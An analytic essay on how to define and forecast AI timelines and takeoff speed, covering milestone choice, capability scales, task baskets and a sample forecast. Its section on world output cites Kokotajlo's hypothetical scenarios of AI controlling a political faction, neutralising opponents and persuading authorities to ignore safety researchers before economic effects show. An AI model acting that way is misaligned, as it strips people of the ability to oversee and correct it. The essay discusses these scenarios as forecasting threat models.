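The problem is subtler if the change is sharp but its location is uncertain. Suppose capability rises by 2 orders of magnitude a year until the loop starts and by 4 a year afterwards, and the end milestone is at 10 orders of magnitude.

| Loop starts at | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
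| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Later timelines go with shorter takeoffs here, whichever date counts as the timeline. Capability rises at the same speed in all three takeoffs, and the later ones are shorter only because they begin with less capability left to gain. Although someone who can't decide between the rows is unsure about the world and not about a definition, the correlation still comes from the same subtraction. It is no evidence that AI improves faster if it arrives later.

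One remedy is to put the end milestone a fixed distance above the start. If it is always 6 orders of magnitude higher, all three takeoffs last 1.5 years, and durations can differ only if the pace differs. The drawback is that "the end of takeoff" then means a different level of AI in each row.

Uncertainty about the capability a milestone requires can change its forecast date substantially. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder is one year, and Lifland's is 125 years. According to the AI Futures Project, substituting Lifland's figure into a version of Kokotajlo's forecast moves the Automated Coder from October 2028 to December 2029.

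Anthropic avoids part of this problem by defining its "dramatic acceleration" threshold as a rate. As Rodriguez describes it, the company reaches the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. This definition specifies the speedup that matters, so no one has to guess how much effective compute it takes. It is still uncertain when the threshold is reached. In August Anthropic believed it hadn't reached it, and METR's range for October includes values on both sides.

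### World output as a yardstick

The forecaster also has to decide what the milestones measure. Christiano's definition uses world output, which has the advantages that governments already publish the figures and no AI company can redefine them.

Kokotajlo argues that economic output is a poor guide to both timelines and takeoff. He cares about the date of the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. So he thinks anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why.

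He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction, whereas AI that speeds up the whole economy probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves, so it never shows up in economic growth. AI might also need only to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring a small group of safety researchers, which is presumably easier than transforming world industry.

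Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on roughly its old trend. Growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. Someone tracking only output would have noticed the shift in power about 150 years late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and it shows only that power can shift without a matching change in output growth.

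The same thing can happen to takeoff speed. In one of his scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly but too expensive to change the economy much, so world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though people lost control at its start.

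Kokotajlo would prefer to judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether there are warning shots (smaller failures that people can learn from), how many different groups have advanced AI, and how worried people are. He concedes that there is no precise test for this, which is a serious weakness because nobody can score the forecast afterwards. His argument is also about danger, but economic output is close to what someone planning taxes or pensions cares about, so it should be one of the forecast's milestones, though not the only one.

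### Baskets of tasks

Davidson's main measure uses a basket of tasks instead of output. The task values come from 2020, and the compute requirements in his model refer to the tasks of 2022. Fixing the basket keeps the milestone from moving, but it leaves out all the work that people take up later, including because AI has done the rest.

For example, suppose AI can one day do 90% of the work people did in 2020. By then people earn half their pay from tasks that nobody did in 2020, and AI can do 20% of those. Automation is then 90% measured on 2020 tasks but 55% measured on current work. A takeoff defined to end at 100% automation of 2020 tasks would finish while people still had plenty to do.

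OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks, may already be an example of this gap. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that AI models matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. New tasks are one possible reason, and another is that the benchmark leaves out much of what people do in their existing jobs.

Updating the basket creates the opposite problem. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* suggests measuring the share of open requests for changes to public software projects that AI could handle. Once AI can handle a type of request, people will use it to clear those requests, leaving open the ones AI can't do. The score could stay flat for years while AI improved. Freezing the list would prevent that, but the answers might leak into training data, and the standards of the human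 maintainers who judge the work could still change.

A narrower basket of tasks is easier to keep up to date. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, named after the US government's database of occupations, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Forecasters could extrapolate these ratings, although the ratings are judgments.

Cotra's test of removing all the people avoids baskets because it covers whatever work exists at the time. Its weakness is that no company will run the experiment.

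The kind of task also affects how wrong a forecast is likely to be. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* notes that forecasters have often expected AI to take longer than it did on games and exams, but expected self-driving cars much too soon. If takeoff starts at a benchmark score and ends with a change in the real world, a forecaster who repeats these errors will put the start too late and the end too early, making the forecast takeoff too short. Self-driving cars are only one case, but using the same kind of task for both milestones has little downside.

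### The capability scale

Effective compute depends on how capability is measured. New algorithms are ten times as efficient if they reach the same capability with a tenth of the training compute, and "the same capability" has to mean the same score on some test. A different test could give a different amount of effective compute for the same system.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and its website now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute. Its model treats the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, chosen to match today's score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa assumes, each order of magnitude adds about 13.5 points. Progress that is steady on one scale is therefore steady on the other. Because the model calculates future index scores from effective compute,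 those scores can't serve as an independent check on the model's effective compute.

Other changes of scale bend the path. Suppose that AI now makes research go twice as fast as it would without AI, and that the speed-up grows like this:

| Years from now | Speed-up | Speed-up minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 17 | 16 |

The last column doubles every year, so by that measure growth is a steady exponential. But the speed-up itself takes 1.58 years to go from 2 to 4, 1.22 years from 4 to 8, and 1.10 years from 8 to 16. The second doubling time is 0.77 times the first, which someone could easily take for a sign of runaway progress. The two measures differ only because the last column subtracts 1 from the speed-up.

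Dates don't depend on the scale. AI reaches an eightfold speed-up after 2.8 years whichever column the forecaster uses. Replacing a duration with a rate removes the need for an end milestone, but it makes the result depend on the scale.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic doubled in speed also depends on the scale used, since it comes from tests with clear right answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that progress on real work has been much less dramatic. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail, so both findings could be right, since they cover different companies as well as different tasks.

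Even a time horizon, which has natural units, depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research estimates that AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is about 20 times its horizon on METR's tasks. At the 2025 pace of one doubling every 3.5 months, that gap equals about 15 months of progress. Anyone claiming that the pace of progress is constant or has doubled should therefore name the scale they used, and ideally show the result on a second one.

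### The interval a decision needs

Arguments about where takeoff starts are easier to settle when someone has a decision to make. Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time it reaches its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. To plan for this, it needs to estimate the time from today until the threshold, a period that many definitions place before takeoff. METR's best guess is that this period had already ended in October.

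A government preparing for an emergency needs a different interval, from the first clear warning to when AI could do great harm. The warning has to be observable, which rules out research adequacy, since nobody is likely to notice when it arrives. A public finding by an outside evaluator would work, although it will come after the event it reports.

The end milestone is harder to choose. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, discuss "self-sufficient AI", which could keep increasing its own numbers if every human died. This is close to production adequacy. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. They discuss how humanoid robots, companies' incentives and unwritten know-how affect the question. Kokotajlo's point of no return could come well before self-sufficient AI. Whichever end milestone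 the forecaster picks, the forecast should allow for the possibility that it never happens.

The forecaster can then estimate how long the interval would last if it began in each of two different years. Estimates of three years for a start in 2028 and five for a start in 2034, for example, show directly how duration depends on date, so nobody has to infer the relationship from a correlation. Greenblatt does this informally when he says he would expect a smaller gap to TED-AI if research parity came in mid 2028. Estimates for unlikely years will be rougher.

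Forecasters also have to state their policy assumptions. Greenblatt mostly leaves out aggressive efforts to slow AI but includes ordinary regulation, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Neither assumption is wrong, but the same beliefs would produce slightly later dates under Greenblatt's.

### A model forecast

With invented numbers, a forecast that follows these choices might read:

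This forecast, dated 1 December 2026, includes ordinary regulation but assumes that no government deliberately slows AI development. Research parity arrives when an outside evaluator with access to the leading AI company concludes that going back to 2020-era AI would slow the company's research more than losing all its researchers. Production adequacy arrives when AI and robots could keep making chips and electricity for AI without any people. Research parity has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Production adequacy has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 and a 10% chance of not arriving before 2100. If research parity arrives in 2028, the median time from then to production adequacy is three years. If it arrives in 2034, the median is five years. Both medians count futures in which production adequacy never arrives as longer than any other. The definitions are the same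 in both cases, and the second interval is longer because growth in computing power will probably slow in the 2030s. Measured from research supremacy instead, the medians are two years and three and a half years.
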